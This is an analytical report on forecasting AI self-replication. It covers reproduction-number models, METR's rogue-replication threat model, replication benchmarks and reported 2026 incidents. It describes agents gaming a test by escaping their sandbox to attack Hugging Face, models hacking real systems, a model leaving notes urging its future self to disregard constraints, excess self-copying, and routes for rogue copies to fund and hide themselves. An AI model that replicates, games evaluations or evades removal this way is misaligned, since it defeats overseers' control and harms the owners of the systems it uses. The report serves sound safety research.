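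The critical number is very sensitive to β. Doubling β to 0.07 lowers it from 463 to 86, and halving β raises it to more than 13,000. Crawley and Tanaka present their theory as a toy model and don't claim that any current population is near the critical number. They note that OpenAI ran about 10,000 agents at once on a mathematics problem but has published results on cybersecurity tasks only for groups of up to 16 agents.

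Two assumptions probably make growth look easier than it would be: that one successful attack lets every agent in the population add copies, and that a larger population is no easier to detect than a small one. If the share of copies removed rises fast enough as the population grows, being larger no longer helps it grow. Still, a test of one agent, or of 16, can't rule out growth in a much larger group.

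### Copies that pay for themselves

Copies could pay for hardware instead of breaking into computers. In November 2024, METR described a threat model it called rogue replication, which begins when the weights of a capable model leave the developer's control through theft, a leak or open release. AI agents outside human control then earn or steal money, buy computing power, start more copies and hide their machines well enough that the authorities can't shut most of them down.

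METR found no decisive barrier to AI agents replicating on a large scale. It estimated that agents that captured 5% of the income from business email fraud, in which criminals trick companies into sending them money, would make hundreds of millions of dollars a year. Agents have no legal identity, which would make buying chips harder but probably not impossible. METR also pointed to gaming graphics cards, which it estimated made up about a tenth of the computing power then available for running AI models. It thought the agent population might grow to the equivalent of thousands or even millions of human workers.

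On the paid route, a copy has to earn more than it costs to run, and the surplus has to pay for at least one further copy before somebody shuts the first one down. If a copy earns e dollars a day, costs c dollars a day to run and needs u dollars to start another,

R = (e − c) × T / u.

Suppose running a copy costs $50 a day, starting one costs $200, and copies survive for 30 days. Each copy must then earn about $57 a day for R to reach 1. If the authorities shut copies down after five days, each must earn $90 a day. A copy that earns less than $50 a day eventually runs out of money, however good it is at installing itself.

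Income also limits the size of the population. At $50 a day per copy, $200 million a year would keep about 11,000 copies running, while a million copies would cost $18 billion a year. If $200 million is 5% of the income from email fraud, all such fraud brings in $4 billion, less than a quarter of that cost, so the agents would need other sources of money or much cheaper hardware. They would also compete with each other and with human criminals for the same victims, which would lower e as the population grew. METR's lower figure of thousands of copies therefore looks much easier to reach than millions.

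METR has been more sceptical about particular models. In August 2025, it judged that GPT-5 was unlikely to pose a catastrophic risk through rogue replication. GPT-5's time horizon on software tasks was a little over two hours at a 50% success rate, and keeping a business and a hidden network of machines running takes much longer. METR reached a similar conclusion about GPT-5.1-Codex-Max in November 2025 and extended it to models that OpenAI might develop in the following six months, a period that ended in May 2026. These assessments are consistent with METR's threat model, which is about whether anything would stop a sufficiently capable population, because they cover only whether a given model is capable enough. They are too old to establish whether the models of late 2026 are.

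### What shifted in 2026

Making capable models smaller would probably raise R more than any other change. A smaller model runs on more kinds of machine, which increases m, and its weights take less time to copy. Nolan reports a warning from Anthropic's researchers that small models could spread across household gadgets such as smart TVs and ovens, though they estimate that such a population might take days to double, which implies slow growth. Copies might also last longer on household devices, because most people never check what software those devices are running.

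Open-weight models are also catching up faster at hacking. They trail closed models by four to seven months, down from six to ten months in 2025, according to The Decoder's *Open-weight models now match frontier cyber performance from just four months ago*. If that gap lasted, an open-weight model could match the hacking ability of OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra, released in mid-November 2026, between March and June 2027. AISI, which measured the gap, cautions that its result doesn't predict whether open-weight models will match the larger jumps closed models made in spring 2026. A model at that level might also be far too large to run on a television.

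The limited supply of suitable chips makes spread harder. Clark notes that the experimental worm Guan and colleagues built relied on computing power it took from machines with graphics processors. Most computers have no processor that can hold a large model. Those that do are expensive, and their owners tend to notice when they slow down or the bill rises. A large model may therefore be removed soonest from the machines that run it best. A small model can use many more machines, but each one does less work per day, which lowers a.

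AI also helps people find and repair weaknesses in software, which could raise or lower R. The average number of known, unpatched weaknesses is the number researchers discover each week multiplied by the number of weeks machines stay unpatched. If discoveries double, exposure stays the same if owners install patches twice as fast, but doubles if they patch at the old pace, as many did before Slammer.

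The early evidence from the UK is mixed. At the start of November, Martin's *UK faces ‘unprecedented rise’ in cyberattacks in coming months, warns cyber chief* (2026) reported that the Linux kernel project had patched more than a thousand vulnerabilities in a month, but that experts had not yet seen a matching rise in exploitation. Three weeks later, the National Cyber Security Centre said AI-assisted attacks had risen markedly since September. None of the weaknesses the attackers used were new, according to Martin's *UK cyber agency seeing ‘marked rise’ in AI-driven attacks* (2026). Attackers apparently still find enough unpatched machines and careless settings to exploit, and faster discovery of new flaws won't change that.

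### The December 2026 range result

On 1 December 2026, AISI's *GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve Zero Energy* reported that two OpenAI models had broken into the hardest simulated company network the institute had built. In April, a model had become the first to complete AISI's test on a small, weakly defended network. The harder network, Zero Energy, has stronger security and no planted way in. AISI built it with the security firm SpecterOps over five months, and the NCSC helped review the design.

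GPT-6.2 Astra succeeded in all 12 of its runs and GPT-6 Astra in all 11 that finished, according to *GPT-6.2 Astra ‘blew through’ the UK’s hardest cyber test in five hours* (Constantin, 2026). The older GPT-5.6 Sol failed every time. GPT-6.2 Astra's true success rate could be as low as 76% (Wilson's 95% interval), but the difference from GPT-5.6 Sol is far too large to be chance. AISI's chief executive, Henry de Zoete, wrote of the test, "We expected this range to hold for a lot longer."

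The models were asked to gain control of the network's research section, not to install a copy of anything. The result is therefore mainly evidence about breaking in. It suggests that strong security settings alone don't make a network unsuitable for an attacker at this level, so m could be larger than a count of carelessly run machines would imply.

The test is much weaker evidence about whether copies would survive. *AI models crack AISI's hardened cyber range* (Zorz, 2026) lists its main limits. The network had automated protection on its machines, but no security team and no human or AI response to an intrusion. AISI had switched off the models' safeguards and one of Windows' own protections, and a configuration error gave the models a better starting position than AISI had intended. The network was also small, with no cloud services, real users or neglected old systems. Some of these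 differences made the test easier than a real attack, but the lack of neglected systems made it harder.

The running times give a rough idea of how quickly defenders would have to act. The median run took 15.4 hours for GPT-6.2 Astra and 42.6 hours for the earlier GPT-6 Astra. If each success led to exactly one new copy, defenders could hold R below 1 by removing each model's copies, on average, within about its median run time. If each network provided ten machines that could run a copy, they would have only about an hour and a half for GPT-6.2 Astra. This is a thought experiment, because both models run on OpenAI's servers and can't copy their own weights.

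A median run of GPT-6.2 Astra cost $168, or about $260 for a full day's work. On the paid route, a copy with similar running costs would have to earn more than $260 a day, which is plausible for a successful criminal but far above the $50 in the earlier example. An open-weight model of the same ability might be much cheaper to run.

### Can defenders keep R below 1?

The optimistic argument is that defenders only have to keep R below 1, which doesn't require blocking every attack or finding every copy. They can also work on several factors at once. Halving the supply of suitable machines, the success rate and the survival time would cut R to an eighth of its former value. With R at 0.5 and copies surviving for two days on average, 10,000 copies would dwindle to about one after five weeks.

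Several findings from 2026 support this view. The NCSC says that AI has not made established security practice obsolete, and attackers still get in through familiar weaknesses. KBY Technologies' *NCSC AI Cyber Step Change* (2026) summarises the agency's advice after the Zero Energy result as exposing fewer systems to the internet and patching within hours. Both measures lower R whether or not the attacker is AI. In Irregular's *Assessing GPT-6 Astra*, a test of attacks on real software and hardware, GPT-6 Astra solved 39% of the "Hard" challenges, compared with 17% for GPT-5.6 Sol. Neither model solved any at the highest level, "Elite". Some targets evidently still resist these models, though Zero Energy's quick defeat is a reason not to expect that to last.

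Air and colleagues are more worried about removal. Once an agent has left the infrastructure it started on and begun to replicate, they write, "there is no single off switch", only a growing number of unowned agents in different places. Removal then depends on thousands of separate machine owners, some of whom will never act. Martin (2026) reports in *AI is set to help cyber attackers much more than defenders* that Dave Chismon, the NCSC's chief technology officer for architecture, says defenders can't yet use AI as freely as attackers can. Chismon expects AI-enabled attacks to grow as automated defences struggle to keep pace. The agency's advice to patch within hours is also demanding, given how many organisations ignored the Slammer patch for six months.

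The optimists seem right about large models for now. These models need scarce, expensive machines whose owners have good reason to investigate, and copying them takes long enough for a security team to react. Removal is more likely to be slow for small models on household devices, which have no security team and whose owners may not replace them for years. If an agent reached one suitable device a week and had a 33% success rate, it would need to survive only three weeks to bring R to 1. Small models can't yet do this without help, but if that changes, the spread threshold could be much lower than current efforts to secure company networks suggest.

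## Whether capable models would try to spread

R measures spread once copies are already trying to replicate. The first attempt could come from a person who releases a replicating system on purpose, or from a model that begins copying itself during other work. A forecast of ability is directly relevant to deliberate release, but a spontaneous attempt also depends on the model's tendency to try.

### Deliberate release

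The UK AI Security Institute notes that people can remove an open-weight model's safeguards quickly and cheaply, and that developers struggle to prevent this. The refusals in Palisade's tests would therefore hardly delay a determined person, who could also choose the best harness, prepare the first few machines and try again if a release failed. Closed models are less suitable because the company can monitor how customers use them and cut off their access.

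The delay between ability and release depends partly on how many people could do it. Suppose N people are able to release a working replicator, and each has a probability p of doing so in a given year. The chance of at least one release within t years is then about

1 − e^(−N × p × t).

If 10,000 people were able to release a self-replicating model, and each had a one in 20,000 chance of doing so in a given year, the chance of at least one release would be 39% in the first year and 78% within three years. If cheaper models and published harnesses raised the number of able people to 100,000, the average wait would fall from two years to about ten weeks. These inputs are invented, and nobody knows the real probability per person. But the number of able people will probably grow quickly once a small open-weight model can replicate, so the wait may be short even if almost nobody wants to release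 one.

### Copying as part of the job

Zhang, Yu and colleagues (2025), in *Dive into the Agent Matrix*, tested whether models would copy themselves without being told to. They had 21 agents, built on 18 models, run an online service on a cluster (a group of computers that share work). In the overload test, requests rose until the service became too slow, and the agent had to get it working properly again. In the shutdown test, an automatic process kept removing copies of the service, and the agent had to keep it available. Each agent did each test ten times.

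In each test, 18 of the 21 agents made at least one copy. The paper's claim that over half showed "a pronounced tendency toward uncontrolled self-replication" refers to making more copies than the task required. In the overload test, 14 agents did this at least once, and in the shutdown test 11 did. "Pronounced" overstates the tendency for some of them, since GPT-4o and DeepSeek-V3 made too many copies in only one of their ten overload runs.

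The table shows some of the results, including the comparison by size:

| Model | Overload: made a copy | Overload: made too many | Shutdown: made a copy | Shutdown: made too many |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 8B | 0% | 0% | 0% | 0% |
| Llama 3.1 70B | 70% | 0% | 0% | 0% |
| Llama 3.1 405B | 80% | 40% | 60% | 30% |
| Llama 3.3 70B | 0% | 0% | 40% | 0% |
| Qwen 2.5 7B | 0% | 0% | 0% | 0% |
| Qwen 2.5 32B | 40% | 20% | 10% | 0% |
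| Qwen 2.5 72B | 100% | 100% | 80% | 0% |
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 100% | 0% | 100% | 90% |

In the overload test, copying rises steeply with model size in the Llama 3.1 and Qwen 2.5 families. Zhang and colleagues infer that more capable models are more likely to multiply out of control if nobody constrains them.

### Inclination, competence or common sense?

Much of the rise in self-replication with model size looks like an effect of competence. In every overload run, Llama 3.1 8B checked how many copies of the service were running, which the paper counts as forming an intention to add more, but it never managed to add one. The logs of other failed runs show agents trying to expand a service that didn't exist or wasn't theirs. A larger model makes fewer mistakes of this kind, so it would copy itself more often even if it were no more inclined to do so.

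Making copies was also a sensible way to interpret the overload task. Adding copies is the usual fix for an overloaded service, and the researchers wrote in their task description that the agent should replicate when the load gets too high. Claude Sonnet 4 did the task well, copying itself in every run and never making too many copies. The agents had permission to use the cluster, and its management software could add copies with a single command. The closed models copied only their agent software, not their weights.

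Llama 3.3 70B's results don't fit a simple rise in self-replication with capability. When the Fudan researchers told it to replicate, it got further than Llama 3.1 70B. In the overload test, it never copied itself, while the older model did so in seven of ten runs. In the shutdown test, Llama 3.3 70B again ranked higher.

Excess copies are better evidence of inclination, because the task doesn't call for them. If making them were a stable trait, agents that did so in one test would tend to do so in the other. Across all 21 agents, however, the correlation between the two tests is about −0.14, indistinguishable from zero. The correlation for making any copy at all is 0.76, so the tendency to make too many apparently doesn't carry over between situations the way the ability to copy does. The tests counted excess copies somewhat differently, which may explain part of the contrast, but some of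 the changes were large. From the first test to the second, the rate of excess copying went from 100% to 0% for Qwen 2.5 72B and from 0% to 90% for Claude Sonnet 4. If the tendency changes this much between two office jobs, it can't be extrapolated to the open internet.

Zhang and colleagues came closest to isolating models' inclination to copy themselves when they repeated the overload test with four agents and told them not to use any cluster resources. Claude 3.7 Sonnet stopped copying itself. OpenAI's o4-mini went from copying itself in nine of ten runs to two, and Qwen3-32B, with its reasoning switched off, still did so in nine. Zhang and colleagues write that the Claude models all complied, but their results table shows Claude Sonnet 4 copying itself in all ten runs. When they also threatened to shut down and replace an agent that failed, o4-mini copied itself in three runs instead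 of two. That difference is far too small to support their suggestion that pressure to survive can override a prohibition.

### The absence of unprompted attempts

In December 2025, the UK AI Security Institute reported no evidence yet that models spontaneously try to replicate, although success on its simplified replication tasks had risen from 5% to 60%. This doesn't really contradict Zhang and colleagues, because an agent that adds copies to an overloaded service is doing its assigned task, whereas the institute is concerned with models that might evade human control.

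The institute doesn't say how many runs it searched for replication attempts. It did search more than 2,700 transcripts for sandbagging, in which a model deliberately does worse on a test than it could, and found no model reasoning about doing so. If 2,700 independent runs contained no replication attempts, the true rate could still be as high as 0.11% at 95% confidence (roughly 3/2,700). At that rate, a model that did a million similar tasks a day would make about 1,100 attempts a day.

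The report covers models released up to October 2025. In 2026, models took unrequested actions during testing on real computers outside the companies testing them.

### The incidents of 2026

The largest incident happened at OpenAI in July. The company was testing how well several models could exploit software flaws, in an environment meant to isolate the agents from each other and the internet. According to METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026), conducted with a researcher from Redwood Research, about 1,200 agents found a way to exchange messages, and about 700 of them joined an attack on Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and data. The agents ran their own code on 41 of Hugging Face's servers, according to Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026).

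The agents were trying to beat the test. Many had impossible tasks, and they attacked Hugging Face mainly to learn how the automatic scorer worked. In its first account, OpenAI (2026) called the models "hyperfocused" on finding a solution. Some agents crashed their own runs in experiments that helped the others, which is hard to reconcile with a drive to survive.

OpenAI's fuller account, *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026), describes no model copying its own weights, though it doesn't explicitly rule this out. The closest thing to spread was the attack's control software, which a description on the programmer Willison's blog calls "self-migrating". The agents used this software as a tool, and the models themselves stayed where they were. The agents also had little need to replicate, because OpenAI had already started tens of thousands of them.

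After this incident, Anthropic reviewed 141,006 of its own test runs. *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (2026) reports that in six of them Claude broke into the systems of three real organisations. According to its prompt, Claude was in a simulation without internet access, but a configuration mistake had left a connection open. Anthropic states that Claude did not exfiltrate itself or deliberately try to escape in any of these runs. But six runs without self-copying are weak evidence about what models do once they reach outside systems. If the runs were independent, the true rate of self-copying could still be as high as 39%.

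One of these runs shows how a step towards replication can arise from an unrelated goal. Claude Mythos 5 set out to publish a malicious software package as part of the exercise, and needed a phone number to open an account. It tried and failed to get money for one in several ways before it found another route. Fifteen real systems then ran the package. A model could similarly start copying itself if more copies would help it finish a task, even if it had no general aim of spreading.

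Meta also said that its models had hacked real systems during testing, according to Axios. In August, the UK AI Security Institute reported that Mythos 5 had taken unauthorised actions online in a test that deliberately gave it internet access, according to Anthropic's *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026). OpenAI then began publishing reports of misbehaviour under a voluntary framework. *In transparency push, OpenAI discloses six more incidents of agents going rogue* (Forlini, 2026) describes the first six, none of which involved a model copying itself. In one, a model in training left notes 27 times telling its future self to disregard its normal constraints. Such notes could pass a tendency from one run to the next even if no weights are copied.

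The lack of a reported case is only moderately reassuring, because companies can take a long time to notice or disclose what their models have done. Forlini (2026) reports in *OpenAI discloses four more rogue AI incidents* that OpenAI rated two later incidents "critical" but didn't discover or disclose them until months afterwards.

### Is there a trend to extrapolate?

The 2026 incidents show that ability matters. A weaker model with the same tendency to cheat could not have broken into Hugging Face, so as models become more capable, their bad tendencies will probably lead to more real incidents. The evidence is mixed on whether the tendencies themselves grow with capability, and these incidents don't show that they do.

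Anthropic's three incidents suggest that newer models are less willing to attack targets they know are real. Opus 4.7, the oldest of the three, kept attacking after it recognised that its target was real. Mythos 5 suspected that it was on the real internet but talked itself out of it. The newest, an internal research model, stopped when it realised the target was real. Anthropic warns against reading much into three uncontrolled cases. At OpenAI, attempts to get around the limits of the test environment became more frequent over one training run that contributed to the main model in the Hugging Face attack. OpenAI thinks that training may have reinforced this behaviour. If so, the increase came from what the training rewarded, not from general capability.

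The setting also has a large effect. When OpenAI later measured how often a model compromised its surroundings during the same kind of test, using the harness and standing instructions that ChatGPT's customers get could cut the rate more than a hundredfold. That is a drop of at least 4.6 units of log-odds, whereas the UK AI Security Institute measured a total rise of 3.35 units in replication success over more than two years. The two figures concern different behaviours, but a forecaster who knew the next model's exact capability score would still know little about how often it would misbehave.

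No spontaneous attempt by a model to copy its weights onto outside machines has been recorded. A forecast of ability can give the earliest date for spontaneous spread, but not an expected date. To estimate an expected date, a forecaster would also need to know the number of runs in which a model has the means to copy itself and the share of those runs in which it tries. The number of runs is growing and companies could count it, but the share could rise or fall with the next change in training.

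Deliberate release is easier to forecast, because the forecaster can assume that somebody will eventually try it. It would come some time after an open-weight model becomes able to spread, and the delay probably shrinks as more people can run such a model. The main uncertainty is still in the ability forecast and in R.

Spontaneous attempts matter most in the months before open-weight models catch up, when only AI companies have the strongest models. A forecast based on downloadable models would then miss the systems most able to spread. METR's *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)* judged that agents inside Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI could plausibly start small "rogue deployments", groups of agents running without human knowledge or permission, but could not make them highly robust.

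## What data a sound forecast would need

A forecast needs results from many models on the same replication tasks. Most published tests cover only a few models at one point in time, and each research group has written its own tasks. RepliBench, which the UK AI Security Institute released in April 2025, covers the widest range of skills.

### What existing tests record

The AI Security Institute designed RepliBench with fault tree analysis, which engineers use to trace an accident back to the combinations of failures that could cause it. The researchers started with an AI system replicating across the internet and worked backwards to the skills it would need. They ended up with 20 families of tasks in four areas:

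- **Obtaining weights.** In one family, the agent has to copy a model's weights to another server past security measures of varying strength, including encryption.
- **Replicating onto new computers.** The agent sets up a copy of itself on another machine in a network, and the copy then has to do the same.
- **Obtaining resources.** Tasks include opening an account with a cloud provider and producing a selfie and a matching identity card to fool an identity check.
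- **Persistence.** The agent builds a system for controlling a network of machines remotely.

The institute gives the number of individual tasks as 86 in one place and 65 in another, and it charts five models but mentions testing seven. The best model, which Air and colleagues identify as Claude 3.7 Sonnet, scored above 50% on 15 families and on the hardest versions of 9.

These are pass@10 scores, which count a task as passed if at least one of ten tries succeeds, so a score of 50% corresponds to a success rate of about 6.7% per try. A model that succeeds in 30% of tries already scores 97%. Pass@10 is therefore good for detecting a new skill but can't be used to track its rise from occasional to reliable success. A forecaster would learn more from the number of successes in each set of ten.

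The models did worst at identity checks, which they failed completely, and at setting up copies that would keep running. Some tried to draw the identity card with simple graphics code. The institute expected rapid improvement because better image generators had appeared since the test. A model could start passing identity checks without reasoning any better, so scores on a text benchmark such as LiveBench would not predict this.

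The latest public RepliBench results seem to be for the third quarter of 2025, so the much stronger models of 2026 have no published score.

A smaller test shows how a combined score can mislead. *SOCK* (Raizada, Chavarria and colleagues, 2025) tested eight models on five tasks in September 2025. The agent had to copy its own code into a folder, start a new process, leave a hidden process running, schedule a program to restart regularly, and copy its code into a neighbouring container. None of the tasks involved copying weights. The models passed 26 of the 40 combinations of model and task.

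The models' results don't track their general capability. Gemini 2.5 Flash, a small, fast model, passed all five tasks, while GPT-5 and three Claude models passed two each. Reluctance could explain some of this, but the paper doesn't report how often the models refused. Each model also seems to have had only one run per task, and a single failure is compatible with a true success rate of up to 95%.

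Raizada and colleagues combine success, speed, stealth and use of computing resources into one "R-score", which is unrelated to the reproduction number. Gemini 2.5 Pro passed every task but got the lowest R-score because it was slow and exceeded its resource limits. Claude 3.5 Sonnet passed two tasks and tied for the highest score. A forecaster could use the separate measurements but not the combined score.

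Google DeepMind's ten self-proliferation tasks range from setting up an email account and installing a model to building a product that people would pay for. AISI's *GDM Dangerous Capabilities* lets others run them from start to finish or one milestone at a time. Because the agent has unrestricted web access, a person has to approve every action by default, which makes hundreds of runs impractical.

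In the talk *Dangerous Capability Evals*, Mary Phuong of Google DeepMind described a way to measure progress before a model's first success. Testers estimate how many bits of help the model needs to finish a task. An expert who picks the best of eight suggestions supplies at most three bits, because 2³ = 8. A task the model completes once in about a thousand unaided attempts needs roughly ten bits. The number of bits needed can fall from one model to the next while the success rate is still zero, so a forecaster could plot it over time and estimate when it will reach a chosen level. This would address the hardest part of the forecast, but AISI has removed the expert-assisted tests from its collection because they were broken.

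### What a pass or a failure proves

RepliBench mostly tests components, while Palisade's eight-step test is end-to-end. Their results support different conclusions:

| Test | If the model fails | If the model passes |
|---|---|---|
| Component | It probably can't replicate by a route that needs this skill | It has the skill in isolation but may not be able to combine it with others |
| End-to-end | It couldn't complete this task with this harness in the runs it had | It can replicate under the conditions of the test |

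A missing skill rules out replication only if every route needs it. An agent that breaks into machines doesn't have to pass an identity check, and an open-weight model doesn't have to steal its own weights. Agents also take routes that the testers didn't plan. In Palisade's second hop, agents gained full control of the target in 94% of runs but logged in to it in only 79%, because the planted weakness let them run commands without logging in. In some other runs, the agent downloaded the weights from Hugging Face instead of copying them from its own machine, although nobody had suggested this.

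A model can also pass every component test and still be unlikely to complete the whole sequence, especially if passing requires only a 50% chance of success in ten tries. A model with a 6.7% chance of completing a step on each try would meet that mark, but it would complete four such steps in a row only about once in 50,000 attempts. Even with ten tries at each step, it would finish only about 6% of the time (0.5⁴). RepliBench also simulates many outside services, and a model that can handle the simulations might still fail with the real ones.

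An end-to-end test can reveal problems that arise between steps, such as a failed handover from one agent to another. A forecaster needs both component tests and end-to-end tests on the same models. They can use the component scores to track progress while end-to-end success is still rare, and the end-to-end results to check how far those scores can be trusted.

### The same tasks on successive models

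Palisade's experiments come closest to the dataset a forecaster needs, with step-by-step logs for three releases each of Claude and GPT. Air and colleagues also published their test environment and prompts, so other researchers could give newer models the same tasks. Those researchers could include a few old open-weight models as reference points, because companies withdraw closed models, but anyone with a copy of an open-weight model can rerun it years later to check whether a new harness or a faster network has changed the results.

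The tasks need several levels of difficulty. Claude Opus 4.6 already succeeded in 81% of Palisade's runs, so that test has little room to measure further progress. Testers could start with a machine to which the agent has a login, replace the login with a planted weakness, and then add a firewall, automated protection and finally a security team. Changing one thing at a time would let them measure how much each defence lowers the success rate.

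Having several difficulty levels also makes each run more informative. On a logistic curve, the information one run gives about a model's position is proportional to p(1 − p), where p is the model's success rate. This is 0.25 at a 50% success rate but 0.0475 at 5%, so testers would need about five runs on the harder task to learn as much as from one run on the easier one.

For each run, testers should record whether the model refused, avoided part of the task, tried and failed, or succeeded. RepliBench's testers saw models claim to have finished without doing anything, skip steps that seemed ethically dubious, or give up early. In Palisade's runs, GPT-5 refused 6% of the time, GPT-5.1 33% and GPT-5.4 56%. If testers had recorded all refusals as failures, they would have underestimated how much the models' ability grew.

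Testers should also keep complete transcripts. In *Evaluating Model Capabilities After Benchmark Saturation*, AI judges compared transcripts from saturated tests (ones that have become too easy) to predict performance on harder tasks. Their squared error was about a fifth that of a baseline that used only the scores. In cybersecurity, removing either the models' reasoning or their tool use from the transcripts raised the error almost fourfold. Companies don't always disclose the reasoning of closed models, so testers may need special access to it.

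Every model should be tested in both a fixed harness and the best one available. *Forecasting Frontier Language Model Agent Capabilities* (Pimpale, Højmark et al., 2025) reports a score of about 33% for Claude 3.5 Sonnet on a software benchmark with a simple harness. The best public harness known to use the same model scored 62%. Results from the fixed harness show how much the models themselves have improved, while those from the best harness show what a determined person could achieve at the time. A rise in the best-harness score could come from the model or the harness.

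A forecast also needs data on the cost and duration of failed attempts. The average cost of a copy is the cost of an attempt divided by the success rate, so if an attempt costs $20 and works one time in ten, each copy costs $200. On the paid route to spread, this is part of what a copy must earn before it can replace itself.

Finally, the dataset should include several general capability scores for each model. The Epoch Capabilities Index uses each model's highest score on each benchmark across different settings, according to *Frontier Lag* (2026), an audit of how academic papers evaluate AI. If a company reported benchmark results at maximum effort but replication testers ran the model at low effort to save money, the index would overstate the ability of the model they tested. Recording the settings would reveal the mismatch, and a second index would show whether the result depends on how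 Epoch AI combines benchmarks.

### How many runs are enough

If all n runs fail, the true success rate is below about 3/n at 95% confidence, because ln 0.05 ≈ −3. Ruling out a success rate above 1% therefore takes about 300 runs with no successes, whereas the Fudan study had ten runs per model.

The table gives approximate numbers for several purposes, at 95% confidence:

| What the testers want to establish | Runs per model |
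|---|---|
| The success rate is below 5%, after no successes | 60 |
| The success rate is below 1%, after no successes | 300 |
| The success rate is below 0.4%, after no successes | 750 |
| A success rate near 50%, to within 10 percentage points | 100 |
| Whether success rose from 10% to 20% between releases (with an 80% chance of detecting it) | 200 |

The 0.4% in the table is roughly the success rate at which R reached 1 in the earlier example of a copy that survived for ten days. GPT-6.2 Astra's median cost on AISI's hardest simulated network was $168 a run, so 750 runs at that price would cost $126,000. A government institute could afford this for a few important models but perhaps not for every release.

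Testers can save money by starting some runs partway through. Suppose a task has three steps, and the model completes each 22% of the time, so that about 1% of full runs succeed. With 300 full runs, the standard error would be about 56% of the success rate. If the testers instead did 100 runs of each step, starting the second and third steps from saved states, the standard error would fall to about 33%. It would take nearly 900 full runs to get the same precision.

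Palisade already saves the state of a machine after a successful copy. For this method, testers would also need to save the contents of the agent's context window. They would need a variety of saved states, because a single unusually tidy machine could make the next step look easier than it usually is. They would still need some complete runs to check the estimate.

More runs of the same task can't replace a wider range of tasks. To correct for related runs, researchers usually divide the number of runs by 1 + (m − 1)ρ, where m is the number of runs per task and ρ is the correlation between runs of the same task. With ten runs on each of 11 tasks and a correlation of 0.5, the 110 runs provide only as much information about replication in general as 20 independent runs. Similarly, 300 failures on one kind of machine don't show that the model would fail on others.

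### Data from real networks

The other factors in R require data from outside the laboratory. Researchers could estimate the supply of machines by combining internet scans with surveys of hardware and unpatched software. They would need to count the machines that have both a known weakness and a powerful graphics processor, because separate totals of a million each might overlap very little.

The number of break-in attempts is hard to observe before AI worms exist. Decoy machines that record attacks could show how often existing malware tries to break in, but an AI agent might work more slowly and choose its targets more carefully. Forecasters would have to combine these records with measurements of how long AI agents take in laboratory runs.

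Removal times should come from real incidents, and researchers need their full range because a few long-lived infections can dominate the average. If owners remove 90% of copies after one day and the rest survive for 100 days, the average is 10.9 days, though a typical copy lasts only one. Leaving out infections that nobody noticed, or that are still active when a study ends, would make removal look faster than it is.

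No laboratory can supply all these data by itself. Internet providers, security companies and device manufacturers each hold some of the data, and they would have to count machines and infections in compatible ways. Until they do, a forecast of spread should give R as a range, even if its estimate of laboratory success is precise.

### Testing the forecast itself

A fair test uses older models to predict the results of newer ones. Pimpale and colleagues tried this with 38 models and six benchmarks, most of which test knowledge and reasoning. They sorted the models by release date into four groups, then predicted each group after the first using curves fitted to all the earlier groups.

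Predictions of each new model's benchmark results from its general capability score had a typical error of 6.8 percentage points, compared with 14.6 points for predictions from its release date. The general score was the first principal component of the other benchmarks, calculated only from models available at the time. Predictions from ratings on Chatbot Arena, a website where people compare models' answers, had an error of 8.0 points.

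Pimpale and colleagues also tested a two-stage forecast, which predicted the general score from the release date and then benchmark results from that score. For the best models, the error was 8.2 points, compared with 12.5 when they predicted benchmark results directly from the date, but the comparison included few such models. Nobody has published a similar comparison for replication.

Palisade's results allow a very small test of release date as a predictor. A straight line in log-odds through the results for Claude Opus 4 in May 2025 and Opus 4.5 in November predicts a 26% success rate for Opus 4.6 in February 2026, but the actual rate was 81%. The first two GPT releases never succeeded, so there was no trend to extend, and the third succeeded in 33% of runs. Two earlier releases are a poor basis for any forecast, but these results show why a test of predictability needs more models and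 more information about each one than its release date.

A better test would start with at least a dozen models and publish the prediction before anyone tests the next ones. The prediction should state the harness, the target, how refusals count and the number of runs, and give a range for each success rate. Pimpale and colleagues set a good example in February 2025 by predicting that the best models would score 54% on SWE-bench Verified with a simple harness and 87% with a strong one by January 2026. For Cybench, a set of hacking challenges, they predicted 55% and 66%. Anyone can now check these figures. It is harder to check a predicted date for a loosely defined danger, such as the dates superforecasters gave Google DeepMind for some of its critical capability levels.

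Researchers should compare at least four predictors on the same new models: release date, a general capability score, a coding score and a cybersecurity score. *Evaluating Human-AI Safety* (2026) recommends choosing predictors separately for each danger, and for cyberattacks it suggests combining coding ability with tests of exploit-writing. That combination might not suit replication as well, because the Claude models' gains in Palisade's test came almost entirely in the steps after the break-in. A test of installing and configuring software might therefore predict their results better than a hacking test.

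Forecasters have to choose their predictors before seeing the results, because with few models some benchmark will fit well by luck. *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks* reports that a single benchmark typically explained 62% of the variance in models' time horizons, while the combined capability score explained 85%. FrontierMath explained 97%, but from only about ten models, and the paper warns that such a high figure is much easier to get with a small sample.

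When the new results arrive, evaluators can score each forecast by the logarithm of the probability it gave to the observed number of successes. This penalises a wrong forecast more if it was narrow. If two predictors were equally good, a given one would still beat the other on five new models in a row about 3% of the time (0.5⁵), assuming the models are independent. Five releases from one company would be weaker evidence, because they share much of their training.

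### What can spoil the series

A change in test tasks can look like a change in ability. The 60% that the UK AI Security Institute reported for summer 2025 isn't comparable to the earlier result of 15 RepliBench families out of 20, because both the tasks and the measure differ. Testers who need to replace a task should run the old and new versions on the same models for a while, so that forecasters can convert one score into the other.

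Tests will have to be replaced if models keep improving. *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis* (2026) argues that saturation and leaked test material will undermine any fixed benchmark, and calls for independent institutions that keep updating their tests. Forecasters would need these institutions to retain enough old tasks to link each new series of results to the previous one.

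Publishing the tasks can also distort later results, because a model that has seen the solutions during training may succeed partly from memory. AISI encrypts the solutions to the DeepMind tasks for this reason, whereas Palisade has published full records of its runs. Testers could keep some comparable targets private and check whether new models do better on the public ones.

The *International AI Safety Report 2026* warns that models increasingly recognise when they are being tested and may then behave differently than they would in ordinary use. In RepliBench, some models refused to continue once they noticed that the environment was simulated, which makes their ability look lower than it is. Testers could randomly assign runs to more and less realistic versions of the same task. A difference in refusals or success would show that realism matters, provided the realistic version wasn't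 also harder.

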